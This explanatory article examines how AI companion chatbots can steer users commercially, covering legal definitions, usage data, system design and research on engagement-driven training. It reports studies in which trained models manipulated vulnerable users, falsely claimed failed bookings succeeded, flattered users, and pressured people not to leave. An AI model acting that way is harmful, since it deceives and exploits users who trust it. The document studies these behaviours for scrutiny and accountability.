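# Hidden commercial and ideological steering by AI companions, and how to expose it

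## What AI companions are and what their users cannot see

An AI companion is a chatbot designed or used for a continuing personal relationship rather than for single tasks. People talk to companions as friends, partners, confidants or characters in a shared story, sometimes for years. Well-known examples are Replika, Character.AI and, in China, Xiaoice and Maoxiang. General assistants such as ChatGPT run on the same technology, but exchanges with them usually end once the user has an answer. According to *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026), the difference is that companion businesses measure the depth and duration of the relationship.

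People confided in software long before the AI companion industry existed. In January 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that rephrased people's sentences as questions, as a psychotherapist might. People confided in it, which alarmed him. Microsoft launched Xiaoice in 2014, the company Luka launched Replika in 2017, and Character.AI opened to the public in 2022 with characters that its users write themselves.

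A person talking to a companion sees little beyond its replies. The operator, the company that runs the service and sets its instructions, knows much more. Opacity means that users or outsiders cannot see what determines a companion's replies and who benefits from them. Steering means shaping a companion's behaviour to move users towards a purchase, habit or belief that someone else wants. Opacity matters because it could let steering go unnoticed for a long time, though it does not prove that steering is happening.

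### Two legal definitions

Two American states have written companions into law, and they drew the boundary in different places. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), usually called SB 243, covers any AI system that converses in ordinary language, gives adaptive, human-like responses and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing human-like features and being able to sustain a relationship across several interactions. There are three exclusions:

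- bots used only for customer service, business operations, productivity, internal research or technical help;
- video-game characters that keep to the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct;
- stand-alone voice assistants that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to stir emotion.

Article 47 of New York's business law has been in force since November 2025. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700*, an AI companion is a system "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship". It must do this by retaining information from earlier sessions to personalise the exchange, asking emotional questions that the user did not prompt, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. The definition excludes customer-service and internal business systems, as well as anything "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical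 assistance.

California's definition is slightly broader than New York's, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, because it requires neither memory nor unprompted questions. The law firm Crowell & Moring warns in *California's Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies* that it may even cover website chatbots and virtual assistants with innocuous purposes. If someone talks to a general assistant every evening about her divorce, the assistant is plausibly a companion in California, since it can meet a social need and she does not use it only for work. In New York, its maker could argue that it designed and marketed the assistant for research and productivity. On a literal reading, a romance app could also fall outside New York's definition if it never asked an unprompted emotional question.

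*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI companion as any AI system that provides companionship to a human, regardless of the designer's intention. This definition is more useful for finding steering, because a suggestion from a trusted assistant can influence a lonely person just as much as one from an app sold for romance. The legal definitions still determine which companies have legal duties to their users, so an examiner needs to know both.

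### How many people, and what they use it for

Estimates of the market's size depend on who is counting. The analytics firm Appfigures found 337 companion apps earning revenue in mid-2025, 128 of them released that year, according to figures collected by Rijo. Consumers had spent $221 million on such apps by that July, and the top tenth of apps took 89% of the revenue. Revenue appears to have grown steeply since then. Romantic and adult apps alone brought in $162.8 million in the first half of 2026, about twice what Appfigures had recorded for the whole category a year earlier, though the two counts may not cover the same kinds of apps. BusinessGhana's *AI companion apps on track* (2025) explains that Appfigures included apps built around synthetic characters with a personality, which left out general assistants. Another firm, Deepsee.io, examined 4,346 companion apps.

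User numbers are less reliable. Xiaoice's operator claims nearly 660 million users, but no auditor has checked the figure. Character.AI had more than 20 million monthly users in May 2026, by Rijo's account. It had about 12 million when it filed for bankruptcy that October, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu's *字节最赚钱的AI，竟然不是豆包？* (2026), which may count users differently. A small, attached audience can evidently bring in more money than a huge, casual one. Huxiu reports that Maoxiang, a ByteDance companion app with between one and three million monthly users, earned more on Chinese iPhones in the first quarter of 2026 than any other generative AI app, including ByteDance's own assistant Doubao, which more than 200 million people use daily.

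American surveys disagree for similar reasons. In May 2026, 35% of adults told the polling firm Verasight that they had tried a companion app, but only 8% called themselves frequent users (*Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026)). The Pew Research Center found that one adult in ten gets emotional support from chatbots (*Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026)), rising to one in five among adults under 30 (*1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026)). The largest recent figure for current use, 27% of adult internet users, comes from Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), but it includes everyone who had used a chatbot for entertainment in the past six months. Of that 27%, 66% had sought entertainment, 20% had turned to AI when lonely, 17% had role-played situations they might face and 9% had used it for romantic chat. So about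 5% of online adults talk to a chatbot out of loneliness, and 2 to 3% do so for romance. In the same group, 83% had used ChatGPT and 8% had used Character.AI, so a good part of this companionship probably happens on general assistants.

Companionship accounts for a small share of conversations on those assistants. Anthropic's 2025 analysis of conversations with its assistant Claude found that less than 0.1% were romantic or sexual role-play. Tom's Guide's *New study reveals how many people are using AI for companionship* reports that, of the 4.5 million conversations examined, 2.9% were emotional conversations of any kind and 0.5% were companionship or role-play. These are shares of conversations rather than users, so someone who asks for help with spreadsheets all week and talks about her marriage on Sunday adds little to the emotional share.

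Even within the dedicated apps, researchers and companies dispute how much of the activity is companionship and how much is play. Character.AI's owner called the service an AI "entertainment platform" in a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), a study of active users, offers support for that description. Only 12.24% of them had first come for companionship, compared with 30.89% for curiosity about the technology and 26.35% for entertainment.

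The share of users who treat a chatbot as a companion depends on how this is measured. For *The Rise of AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI. Only 11.8% chose companionship as their main purpose, but 51.0% used words such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner" in free-text descriptions of the chatbot. Of those surveyed, 237 donated their chats. Emotional and social support came up in 80.3% of the donated sessions, and romantic or intimate role-play in 68.0%. The donors were volunteers, a language model classified the sessions, and the researchers acknowledge that a love scene may be part of a story rather than a relationship.

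People also move from one kind of use to the other. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed Character.AI users again after about a year and found that those who had used chatbots more intensively at the start reported more companionship use (a moderate standardised coefficient of 0.32) and more self-disclosure (0.28). Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants answered the follow-up, and a survey like this cannot show that the early use caused the later attachment. Still, the finding makes "entertainment" a weak reason for exempting a service from scrutiny.

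### What the software consists of

A modern companion runs on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous body of text to continue a passage plausibly. Developers then train it further to give the replies they want. In a common method, people rate sample answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers adjust the language model to score well on those predictions. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that this can reward anything that wins approval, possibly including an authoritative tone on a wrong answer. Developers can also train for targets other than ratings. Knox and colleagues note that Xiaoice's developers explicitly optimised it for engagement, meaning how long and how often people use a service.

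The operator gives the model standing instructions, called the system prompt, which the user normally never sees. The prompt often contains or accompanies a persona, with a name, a personality and a way of talking. On Character.AI, other users write many of the personas, so a stranger may have written the one a user confides in. A memory store saves facts about the user (her sister's name, the job she hates) and feeds them back to the model in later conversations. Court documents filed in Texas in December 2024, as summarized by Rijo, list Character.AI's human-like cues: typing indicators, "um" and "uh", pauses that imitate a person composing a message, and a voice with tone and inflection. These cues add nothing to the content of an answer and make it easier to mistake the output for a person's.

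In a typical design, each time the user sends a message, the operator's software combines the system prompt, the persona, some saved facts, the recent conversation and the new message into one long text. The model continues that text, and the app displays the continuation as the character's reply. The user can see the conversation and her own message, but an instruction to mention a certain product would be in a part she cannot see. A model that had learned in training to mention the product could do so without an instruction.

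### What stays out of sight

Users cannot see how the model works internally, what the operator has instructed and trained it to do, what happens to their personal data, or who owns or pays for the service.

Only the model's inner workings are hidden for technical reasons. What the model has learned is spread across a vast set of numbers, and nobody can read directly from them why it produced one sentence rather than another. Carroll and colleagues observe that even designers do not fully understand these systems. Better research tools may help explain how the models work, but an operator cannot provide that explanation just by deciding to be open.

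Keeping instructions and training goals secret, by contrast, is a decision. The system prompt is a piece of text, and a company's engineers chose the measure it trains towards. Operators can have reasons for not disclosing either, such as preventing competitors from copying them or users from exploiting them to get round safety rules. Publishing a training goal would still leave some of the technical problem unsolved, because it does not reveal everything the model learned while being trained towards it.

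The operator can find out what personal data the memory store contains, who can read it, and whether it is used for advertising or further training. The operator can also tell the user, or let her see for herself.

How a companion app makes money and who owns it can change while the character on the screen stays the same. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Character.AI's advertising revenue grew from $0.5 million to $2.5 million a month within 13 months. In October 2026, the company announced a court-supervised sale in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). A user could keep chatting with the same character throughout and learn neither fact from the chat. Outsiders in the trade can also have trouble telling what an app is. Deepsee.io found a girlfriend app running under the store identifier of a QR-code scanner.

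### Persuasion, steering and manipulation

Influence is not wrong in itself. A friend who talks someone into seeing a doctor has influenced her, and many people want that from a companion. Persuasion is influence that a person can recognise and weigh, typically because it comes with reasons. Manipulation is influence that works by being hidden or by exploiting a weakness. Steering can take either form. A companion steers by persuasion when it clearly labels a recommendation and gives honest reasons for it, and by manipulation when it passes off the same recommendation as a friend's worry.

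Carroll and colleagues distinguish such cases by four elements, which they treat separately because scholars do not agree on a single definition.

A system has an incentive to behave in a certain way when doing so raises the reward it receives in training. More formally, if a path in a diagram of causes and effects runs from the system's action, through some state of the user (such as her mood or beliefs), to the reward, the system has an incentive to influence that state, though it may never do so.

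They use "intent" to mean that the system behaves as if it were planning, acting on the incentive reliably rather than by accident. They do not claim that it has a mind. One suggested check is to change the circumstances and see whether the system adapts its behaviour to keep its influence.

Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change what she does, believes or prefers. Carroll and colleagues think it is probably necessary for manipulation. If she is aware of the attempt, they would call it persuasion when she agrees and coercion when she does not.

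Influence harms a user when it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been. Judging this requires deciding what would have happened without the influence and what counts as worse off, and both are open to argument.

Suppose a woman tells her companion that she is exhausted, and it replies with sympathy and recommends a sleep app by name. That reply could have quite different causes.

Perhaps nobody paid for the recommendation, and the model named the app because the name occurs often in its training text and was therefore a likely answer. It would then be ordinary advice, good or bad, with no hidden sponsor.

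Suppose instead that the app's maker pays the operator for each installation, and the system prompt tells the model to bring up the app whenever a user mentions tiredness. This is steering, and the people behind it have put their intent in writing. Carroll and colleagues concentrate on manipulation that no designer intended, which is harder to prove. How covert the steering is depends on how the app is presented. The woman can judge for herself if the suggestion has a visible label and a fair account of what the app does, but without the label she mistakes a commercial placement for concern.

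It is also possible that no one wrote any such instruction. The operator may have retrained its model on conversations that had ended in purchases, and the model may have learned to suggest products to tired people who had just confided something, because that was when they bought. The operator's own staff might not know. A pattern across many conversations would be evidence of intent, for instance if the suggestions clustered around moments of distress and changed their wording after a refusal.

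None of this reliably predicts harm. The sponsored app might help her sleep, though one could still object that the recommendation bypassed her judgement. She might pay for the unsponsored one while an illness goes untreated. Covertness also comes in degrees, since she may know that the service carries advertising but not that this sentence is an advertisement. Carroll and colleagues leave open which kinds of ignorance should count. For companions, the most important seem to be not knowing who wanted the sentence there and not knowing which of her disclosures triggered it. She cannot work out either from the wording of a single reply.

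### Why attachment matters

A shop's chatbot could recommend the same sleep app, but a companion's user has already told it more and believes she is having a different kind of conversation. Among the people Elon University surveyed, 39% had told AI things they would not tell other people and 73% said they were open and honest with it. Only 31% had much trust that the conversations were private, so many of them confide without counting on privacy. In the Character.AI survey of 2025, Zhang and colleagues found that people with smaller social networks disclosed somewhat more to their chatbots. The link was weak, but it is concerning because these users have fewer people to check a suggestion with.

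A customer in a shop expects to be sold something and treats the advice with caution, but someone talking to a companion at bedtime has less reason to. Among Elon University's survey respondents, 36% agreed that AI cares about their well-being, 46% placed a lot of trust or complete trust in its information and advice, and 11% had used it to explore how to vote. One described AI as "my only real buddy that won't betray me". Another wrote that AI does not care about them but "is good at making me feel like it does". It is reasonable to infer from answers like these that attached users become less wary of a sales pitch or a political message, but the answers do not measure that effect.

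## Tracing who can change what a companion says

An examiner who wants to know why a companion recommended a sleep app to an exhausted woman can trace each stage between her message and the reply on her screen. Several people and companies can alter the reply along the way, and one stage can be changed without changing the others.

### From the message to the screen

A companion's reply starts with a language model that the operator may not have made. In 2023, the companion app Chai was testing a chatbot built on GPT-J, a freely available model. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) reports that swapping in another developer's version of GPT-J made conversations about 16% longer. A supplier's choices, including any limits on political subjects, carry through to the companion. An operator that rents its model over the internet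 may also depend on the supplier to tell it when the model changes.

The operator can then train the model further. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta did this for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Paid annotators compared and rewrote replies under Meta's guidelines, and engineers chose which real user conversations to train the model on. Users also influenced the result by continuing a chat or giving a thumbs-up. Meta typically gave each new version to a random tenth of its traffic for a week while another tenth kept the current one. Two friends comparing the same character's replies that week could have been talking to differently trained models.

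The system prompt is quicker to change than the model itself. To tone down an over-agreeable version of ChatGPT in April 2025, OpenAI rewrote the system prompt late on a Sunday night. Restoring the previous model took about another day, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). That speed is useful in an emergency, but it also makes it easier for an employee to change a chatbot's instructions without permission, as happened with xAI's Grok.

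On services with user-made characters, the software also adds the description that the character's author wrote. Meta runs automatic safety checks when someone creates or edits a character, and human reviewers look at the doubtful ones. A character that speaks warmly of one brand might well pass, since the checks look for unsafe content. Nie and colleagues also report that, in staff tests, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8% over seven versions of Meta's models. This helps users who want a character to stay in role, but it also gives the character's author more control over what it tells other people.

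Saved facts about the user can also change what a companion says. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes user profiles with age, gender, occupation, interests and personality, which the software used when choosing topics and replies. Users can often add to these saved facts, and sometimes the model can too. Some of the ChatGPT users interviewed in *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (Lee, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) had let their companion write its own standing instructions or organise its memory files. Text the model wrote can therefore shape its replies months later without anyone at the company intervening.

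The software may also fetch material during a conversation. Xiaoice had a database of popular topics from internet forums, and a ranking program chose among them by relevance, freshness, popularity, the user's likely interests and how often other users had taken up the topic. In a sample conversation reproduced by Zhou and colleagues, a man says he is bored and going to bed. The chat moves on to a singer, and Xiaoice plays him a song and eventually offers to remind him when concert tickets go on sale. Nothing suggests that anyone paid for this, but an advertiser could insert material at the same point.

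Finally, the software may produce several candidate replies, choose one to show, and pass it through a safety filter. Xiaoice could retrieve up to 400 candidates for a single message. Meta's filter rejects unsafe messages from users and unsafe replies from the model.

| Stage | Who can change the result | What the user might notice | What record could remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | The supplier; the operator, by switching model or version | A sudden change in tone, humour or knowledge | Model name and version at the operator; training records at the supplier |
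| Operator's training | Engineers, annotators, and users through their reactions | Often nothing, if the change is gradual | Training data, annotators' guidelines, the definition of the reward, results of live tests |
| System prompt | Any employee with access | A new habit or forbidden subject overnight | Dated versions showing who made each change |
| Character description | Its author, often another user; the operator, through its checks | A character with new opinions or interests | The text and its editing history |
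| Memory store | The user, the operator's software, and sometimes the model | False memories, or suggestions that fit uncannily well | The entries, with their dates and origins |
| Material added during the conversation | The operator, its data suppliers, and advertisers if the operator admits them | A topic, song or product she did not ask about | A log of what the software fetched and why it ranked first |
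| Choice among candidates | The operator, through the ranking model | Nothing, since she never sees the alternatives | The rejected candidates and all the scores |
| Output filter | The operator or a moderation supplier | Refusals, stock phrases, abrupt changes of subject | A log of blocked replies and the rule behind each |

The last column lists what an operator could keep, though users normally see little of it. Rejected candidates are bulky and easy to discard. A company that stores only the chat transcript may be unable to reconstruct why a reply appeared, even if it wants to.

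### How Chai selected replies that kept people talking

A companion can be steered without an instruction. The system that Irvine and colleagues tested on Chai's users used a second, smaller model to choose among the chatbot's replies, but had no rule about keeping people in the app.

They began with 50 million partial conversations, each ending in a chatbot reply. For each reply, they knew how many more messages the user had sent and whether the user had pressed the button for a different answer. They used these records as labels, so nobody had to rate the replies by hand. In one version, a reply was labeled 1 (engaging) if the user sent at least two more messages and did not ask for a different answer, and 0 (not engaging) otherwise.

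The smaller model, known as a reward model, learned to predict that label. For a reply *r* and the conversation before it, *c*, its score was an estimated probability:

R(r) = P(label = 1 | r, c)

Whenever a user wrote something, the chatbot produced four candidate replies. The reward model scored all four, and the app displayed the highest scorer.

Irvine and colleagues randomly assigned new users to the plain chatbot or to one of three reward models and followed them for thirty days. The figures below are changes relative to the plain chatbot.

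| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

A 30% relative gain means that if 100 of 1,000 users would have stayed with the plain chatbot, about 130 would stay with the selected replies. The margin of error on the retention figures is about 4.5 percentage points. The study's summary also mentions conversations up to 70% longer, but its results tables don't include that number and the text still has an "X" in place of a few figures, so the thirty-day test is safer to rely on.

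It also shows that the model that lengthened conversations most did the least for retention. An examiner who looks only at session length could therefore miss a system that brings people back every day for short chats.

Choosing among just four replies can change a companion's habits a good deal. Suppose one candidate reply in ten contains a personal question and the reward model always scores those replies highest. The chance that at least one of four independent candidates contains a personal question is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%, so the user would see one in about a third of replies. With sixteen candidates, that share would be 81%. Irvine and colleagues found that going from four candidates to sixteen lengthened conversations by about a further 14%, though it also required more computation.

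The selection left the chatbot unchanged, so an inspector who obtained only the chatbot model and its system prompt would find no sign of the engagement target.

### Xiaoice and the count of conversation turns

Chai was following an older practice. Xiaoice's developers judged their work by "conversation-turns per session", the average number of exchanges between user and chatbot in one sitting. Zhou and colleagues report an average of 23. They describe conversation as a series of decisions, in which the software picks a skill or a reply at each turn to maximize the expected number of turns. In practice, the developers worked largely by trial and error, keeping the features that did well in live tests. One feature changed the subject when the user's messages became bland ("OK", "I see"), and it added half a turn to the average session.

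They saw that developers might game such a measure, since a chatbot can stretch a conversation by repeatedly asking "what do you mean?" They therefore averaged it over one to six months, because people tire of such a chatbot and stop coming back. They also argued that useful skills, such as booking a ticket quickly, shorten the current conversation but build trust that leads people to talk to the chatbot more later.

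This is a reasonable defence against tricks that annoy people, but it does much less against effective ones, such as encouraging someone to rely on the chatbot instead of her friends, because those could also raise the long-run average. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018) gives the longest single session in China as 7,151 turns over more than 29 hours, and presents such sessions as evidence of Xiaoice's value to its users. We can't tell from the count alone whether a user was delighted or unable to stop. Knox and colleagues suggest that engagement targets like Xiaoice's may be among the causes of harmful traits in companions, but they did not test this hypothesis.

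### Training that finds the susceptible users

Averages can also hide what happens to a minority. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took a small version of Meta's Llama 3 that already had safety training and had it talk to other language models, which played the users and gave its replies the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each round of conversations, they trained the model to make well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely, without ever telling it to manipulate anyone.

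At first, all the simulated users gave feedback that a model could exploit. In a therapy scenario, the users wanted to do something destructive and rewarded the model for encouraging them. Within a few rounds, the model was supporting drug abuse and violence. In a booking scenario, the reservation tool failed but the user couldn't see the failure, and the model learned to report that the booking had gone through.

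Williams and colleagues then made the therapy scenario more realistic. Only 2% of the users rewarded harmful encouragement, and the rest preferred sound advice. Background notes described the 2% as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. The trained model gave harmful encouragement to the 2% and behaved properly with everyone else, because treating the two groups differently earned the most approval. It still targeted the 2% when the notes did not call anyone gullible, as long as something else distinguished the groups.

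Standard tests for flattery and toxic language missed this, as the trained model scored about the same as the original when 2% of users were vulnerable. Adding safety examples helped little, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. In the booking scenario, using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the trained model learned to talk users out of travelling instead, which is harder to spot.

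The experiments show that ordinary feedback training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it does so in real products. The researchers designed the users' weaknesses, and the conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. Training over as many as ten steps became unstable and did not clearly increase the harm. A companion relationship may last for months, which the simulations did not reproduce. But a companion's memory store holds the kind of information that distinguished the simulated users from one another.

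### Training on real people's reactions

Meta has since published results from training its general assistant, Meta AI, on the reactions of real users (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). Users can put a heart on a reply, and about one reply in a thousand gets one. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety, giving the hearts no weight, a moderate weight or a heavy one. In a live test with at least a million messages per version, the moderate version received 9.7% more hearts than the baseline. The heavy version received 28% more, an increase from roughly 1,000 hearts per million replies to 1,280. The biggest increases came in role-play, relationship support and companionable chat.

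The tone became more cheerful, and the model began saying goodbye for no reason. Users tend to give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" had been twice as likely as others to get one. The share of replies with the word rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the heavy version, which sometimes said goodbye several times in a row. Its helpfulness score fell by 16%. Managers at Meta probably didn't ask for the goodbyes.

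Meta's stated goal for its characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger was engagement. Nie and colleagues measured its "breadth", roughly how regularly people used the characters, and its "depth", the amount of use among those who used them at all. Of eight versions released after the launch in July 2024, seven beat the model they were tested against, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Meta mainly used annotators' preferences as the reward. It used predictions of whether a user would continue or give a thumbs-up only to help select training examples, partly because thumbs-ups are also common around the flattery at the end of a chat.

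Nie and colleagues could not fully control what their model picked up in training. They removed every emoji from the text that the reward model scored, so that it could not reward them, but the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They concluded that the model was copying the style of earlier messages in its training conversations. A bias toward a brand or an opinion could conceivably spread in the same way, and an auditor who checked only what the company rewarded would not find the cause.

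### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented public failure of learned behaviour involved ChatGPT, a general assistant that many people use as a companion. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used at the time. OpenAI said the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company began restoring the earlier model on 28 April.

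The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, together weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check. The memory feature sometimes made the flattery worse, though OpenAI had no evidence that it generally did so. This was OpenAI's early assessment of its own update, and the company did not publish the data behind it.

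Before the release, a few of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but none of the company's tests measured flattery specifically, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI relied on the users' ratings and released the model. It did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. Afterwards it promised to test for flattery before each release, to treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a release, and to announce even minor updates.

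There is no sign that OpenAI intended its model to flatter users. It reversed the update within days, partly because the flattery was blatant and many people saw it at once. A milder tendency in a companion app with fewer users might continue for much longer before anyone complained.

### Why intent is hard to prove

Steering is ordered when someone in control deliberately sets the companion's replies to favour a product, habit or belief, for example through an instruction or a choice of training examples. It is learned when training produces the same tendency without anyone choosing it. The difference affects who is to blame and how to fix the problem. Deleting a line from the system prompt may end ordered steering, but a learned tendency may need retraining.

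Two companions can give similar replies for different reasons. Suppose one recommends a sleep app because its company instructed it to in the system prompt, while another learned to do so from conversations that ended in purchases. An examiner sends each companion 1,000 messages from tired users, and each names the app in 300 replies, in much the same words. This is good evidence that both companions push the app, but she cannot tell from the transcripts that only one company decided to promote it.

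Carroll and colleagues suggested changing the circumstances to see whether the system adapts, but this test can even lead her to suspect the wrong company. A fixed instruction may produce the same clumsy recommendation every time, while a trained model may wait for a better moment or try a different approach after a refusal. The trained model's behaviour would look more purposeful even though nobody planned it. Williams and colleagues compare the targeting in their simulations, which arose without an attacker, to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model to appear only on a certain cue.

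Asking a companion for its reasons is also not a reliable way to learn why it gave an answer. When Williams and colleagues had their trained models write out their reasoning before replying, the reasoning nearly always presented the harmful advice as good for the user. Researchers already know that such written reasoning can differ from the process that produced the answer.

A habit is sometimes recognizable as learned because it works against the company's interests. Meta AI's needless goodbyes, for example, cut short conversations that Meta would presumably have liked to continue. A bias that earns the operator money is more ambiguous, because it could be either learned or deliberate.

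*When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) applies inverse reinforcement learning, a method that looks for the goal that would best explain a series of observed choices, to real conversations with GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika. It infers the chatbots' goals from their behaviour because companies rarely disclose what they reward in training, and such disclosures often fail to predict how the finished system behaves. The method can show what goal a companion acts as if it were pursuing, but not who wanted it to, and more than one goal may fit the same conversations.

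Some cases fall between biases a company ordered and biases a model learned in training. Meta openly chose engagement as its goal, annotators picked the replies they found engaging, and the share of positive-sounding replies rose from about 45% to 60% over fifteen versions. Whether Meta ordered the extra positivity depends on how responsible a company is for the foreseeable results of a goal it chooses. A company that discovers a profitable learned bias and leaves it in place has decided to keep it, even if it did not create it. Internal records are the most direct evidence of such a decision, including dated system prompts, definitions of the reward, test results, and messages showing who read them and when.

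### What users make of unexplained changes

Users usually have none of these records and must guess from the companion's behaviour. Lee and colleagues studied people in close relationships with chatbots, mostly ChatGPT, through 13 interviews, 43 survey responses and 41,867 posts and comments from a Reddit forum about AI partners. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025 with little warning. A third of the forum discussions analysed were about changes to the model and ways of coping with them, and the posts about the changes were markedly more negative than the rest. The forum's mood had been improving before the release and slowly worsened after it.

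Some people described their companions as "lobotomized" or "censored". One said the change had disrupted a personal rhythm she relied on to manage herself. Others preferred the new model, including one who was glad her companion was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic". These views come from people attached enough to join such communities, and the trend on the forum cannot prove that GPT-5 caused the change in mood. But their accounts show how strongly a decision about a general product can affect someone who regards it as a partner.

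Few of them gave up. They repeated familiar phrases to bring back the old personality, rewrote their instructions, or copied their memory files to a competitor's chatbot. One found that her companion said the same things on Grok as it had on ChatGPT, though "maybe a little less poetic". Her experience suggests that much of what a user recognises as her companion can come from text she is able to copy, while some of its manner comes from the model.

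Many interviewees thought of the company and the companion as separate. They generally saw an update as something OpenAI had done to their companion, and some felt that the companion was being silenced. They also credited companions with real influence over their lives, and one said she had left her religion partly because of her companion. People who see the company and the companion as separate may be quick to blame the company when their companion turns cold, but slow to suspect it when the companion warmly recommends something.

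## Checking for pressure to stay, pay or buy

An examiner can judge a companion's warm recommendation more easily after learning how the operator makes money. The business model shows whether the company gains when users stay longer, subscribe or buy something, though it doesn't prove that the companion pressures anyone. The examiner can use it to decide which conversations to look at first.

### Where the money comes from

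Most companion users pay nothing. Subscriptions convert "well under 5 percent" of them across the category, according to Deepsee.io research covered by the marketing trade site PPC Land. As an illustration, suppose that an app has 12 million monthly users and that 5% of them pay $9.99 a month, the price Rijo gives for Character.AI's paid plan:

12,000,000 × 0.05 × $9.99 ≈ $6 million a month

This is about the most the app could earn from subscriptions at that price. The real share is lower, and app stores take a commission. The other 11.4 million people bring in no subscription money, but answering each of their messages costs money.

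Character.AI's actual figures were worse. *一家AI明星公司申请破产* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that former chief executive Karandeep Anand spoke of more than 20 million monthly users, an average of 75 minutes' use a day and annualised revenue of just over $30 million. That is roughly $2.5 million a month, or about 12 cents per user. Even if all of it had come from $9.99 subscriptions, only about 1.25% of users would have been paying. Running the service cost millions of dollars a month, and Anand admitted that the company had not made earning money a priority until 2025. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company blamed its legal costs in its bankruptcy filings, but also told the court that the business was unsustainable even without them.

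An operator in that position can try to turn free users into subscribers or sell their attention to advertisers. Longer conversations help with both, since they leave room for more ads and make users more likely to reach a limit they must pay to remove. But the operator also has a reason for restraint, because a user who feels pestered may leave for good.

Small operators have the same incentives and fewer people watching them. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) found small companion sites, many with a single operator, that used emotional attachment to earn money and whose developers could read users' private chats. On such a site, one person may write the system prompt, set the price and read what users confide.

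### What happens when a user says goodbye

A farewell is a good place to look for pressure to stay, because the user has just said she wants to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports farewells in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a companion for well-being. The share passed 50% in very long conversations, so the heaviest users are also the most likely to say goodbye.

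The researchers then tested six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion, and sent a prewritten goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers recorded the reply. They did this 200 times per app, with a new account or a fresh conversation each time so that earlier chats could not affect the result. Two of the researchers read all 1,200 replies and judged whether each was emotionally manipulative, and they almost always agreed.

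PolyBuzz gave manipulative replies to 59% of the goodbyes, Talkie to 57%, Replika to 31%, Character.AI to 26.5% and Chai to 13.5%. Flourish gave none. The study's headline figure of 37% is the average for the five commercial apps (374 of 1,000 replies). Including Flourish would lower it to 31%.

Flourish is a public benefit corporation and sold no premium extras at the time, which fits the idea that pressure depends on the business model. But one app is weak evidence, and Chai doesn't fit the idea well. Chai carried advertisements and had experimented with selecting replies that kept people talking, yet it had the lowest share of the five. The test method may explain this. De Freitas and colleagues tested only Chai and Flourish through a programming interface for developers, which may not behave exactly like the app on a user's phone. An examiner should test the version that ordinary users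 get.

The audit also does not establish who was responsible for the replies. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and some possessive replies may have come from characters whose creators wanted them to act like jealous boyfriends. The operator still chooses which characters to show new users. De Freitas and colleagues do not know whether the replies came from training or instructions, or whether they were unintended.

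### Whether the pressure works

De Freitas and colleagues tested how such replies affect people in three experiments, registering their hypotheses and analyses in advance (the paper's summary counts four experiments). In the first, 1,161 American adults talked for fifteen minutes with "Jessie", a companion built on GPT-4, and then had to send a goodbye. Jessie answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative lines from the audit, chosen at random. Participants could then click a button to end the conversation or continue for up to ten minutes. They were paid for the extra time but did not know beforehand that they would be.

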